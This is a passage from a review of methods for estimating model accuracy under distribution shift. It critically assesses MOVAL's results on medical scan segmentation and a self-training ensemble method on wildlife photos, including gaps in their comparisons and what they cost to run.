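| Prostate, synthetic | 12.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Prostate, natural | 18.9 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, synthetic | 23.2 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, natural | 51.8 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

*MAE of the estimated F1 score in percentage points.*

The claim that MOVAL cuts the segmentation error by more than 50% is correct for F1 but not for the other measures. With synthetic and natural shifts weighted equally, the error in estimated F1 fell by 51% for the heart and by 52% for the prostate and brain lesions together. The error in estimated sensitivity fell by 29% for the prostate and brain lesions but did not fall for the heart, where it was 3.07 points for the best existing method and 3.09 for MOVAL.

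The brain scans show most clearly that a method can do well on synthetic shifts and poorly on real ones. MOVAL's error in estimating F1 is 2.1 points under 83 artificial changes to the scans but 25.5 points on scans from 12 other scanners. A hospital that tested MOVAL only on altered copies of its own scans would expect it to work very well, and could then badly misjudge a network's performance on a new scanner.

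The group that built MOVAL, which includes Roschewitz and Glocker, produced these results. The comparison leaves out COT, agreement-based methods and Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check, all of which Li and colleagues name as possible future additions. It therefore shows that class-wise calibration improves older confidence-based methods, but not that MOVAL is the best available choice. Li and colleagues also choose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure. If they used target results to choose, the ensemble's reported errors are too low, because a developer would have to choose without target labels. Class-wise ATC is simpler, has nearly the same advantage in most rows and leaves less room for such a choice.

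MOVAL needs relatively little validation data. Li and colleagues recommend about 60 images per class for classification, 12 slices for two-dimensional segmentation and 6 full scans for three-dimensional segmentation. Many field data sets, however, cannot provide 60 images for their rarest classes. For acceptable results under severe shifts, Li and colleagues also recommend checking the estimates on a small labelled sample from the target data.

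### Self-training ensembles on wildlife photos

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, tested two versions of their method on 59 image and text tasks. On iWildCam, one version's estimation error was at least 70% lower than that of existing methods. Its F1 score for finding the photos that the classifier got wrong was also at least 4.7% higher.

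The ensemble can help detect a mistake even when none of its networks gives the right answer. If a photo shows an animal that is missing from the training data, no network can name it, but the networks in a varied ensemble tend to give different wrong answers. Most of them then disagree with the classifier's prediction, and the method correctly counts it as a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that retraining on the suspected mistakes made the next ensemble more accurate when some of the new labels were right, and kept the networks' answers varied on the remaining inputs.

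The estimate is provably close to the true accuracy if the ensemble meets three conditions. It must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right, it must keep disagreeing with the classifier on the suspected mistakes, and on the remaining mistakes its members must either be right or disagree with each other.

The 70% reduction is hard to compare with newer results because the study appeared before ATC and COT. On these photos, self-training was much better than the methods available in 2021, but this doesn't show that it would beat plain ATC, or GDE with the distance check.

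Such comparisons are rare mainly because the training must be repeated for every classifier and target set. Roschewitz and Glocker left the method out because they would have had to train over 3,000 ensembles, including 2,850 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions alone (30 classifiers on 95 target sets). If each case took five rounds with five networks per round, 3,000 cases would require 75,000 training runs. A wildlife agency with one classifier and one new set of photos would need only 25, so a method that requires too much training for a large benchmark may still be practical for a single use.
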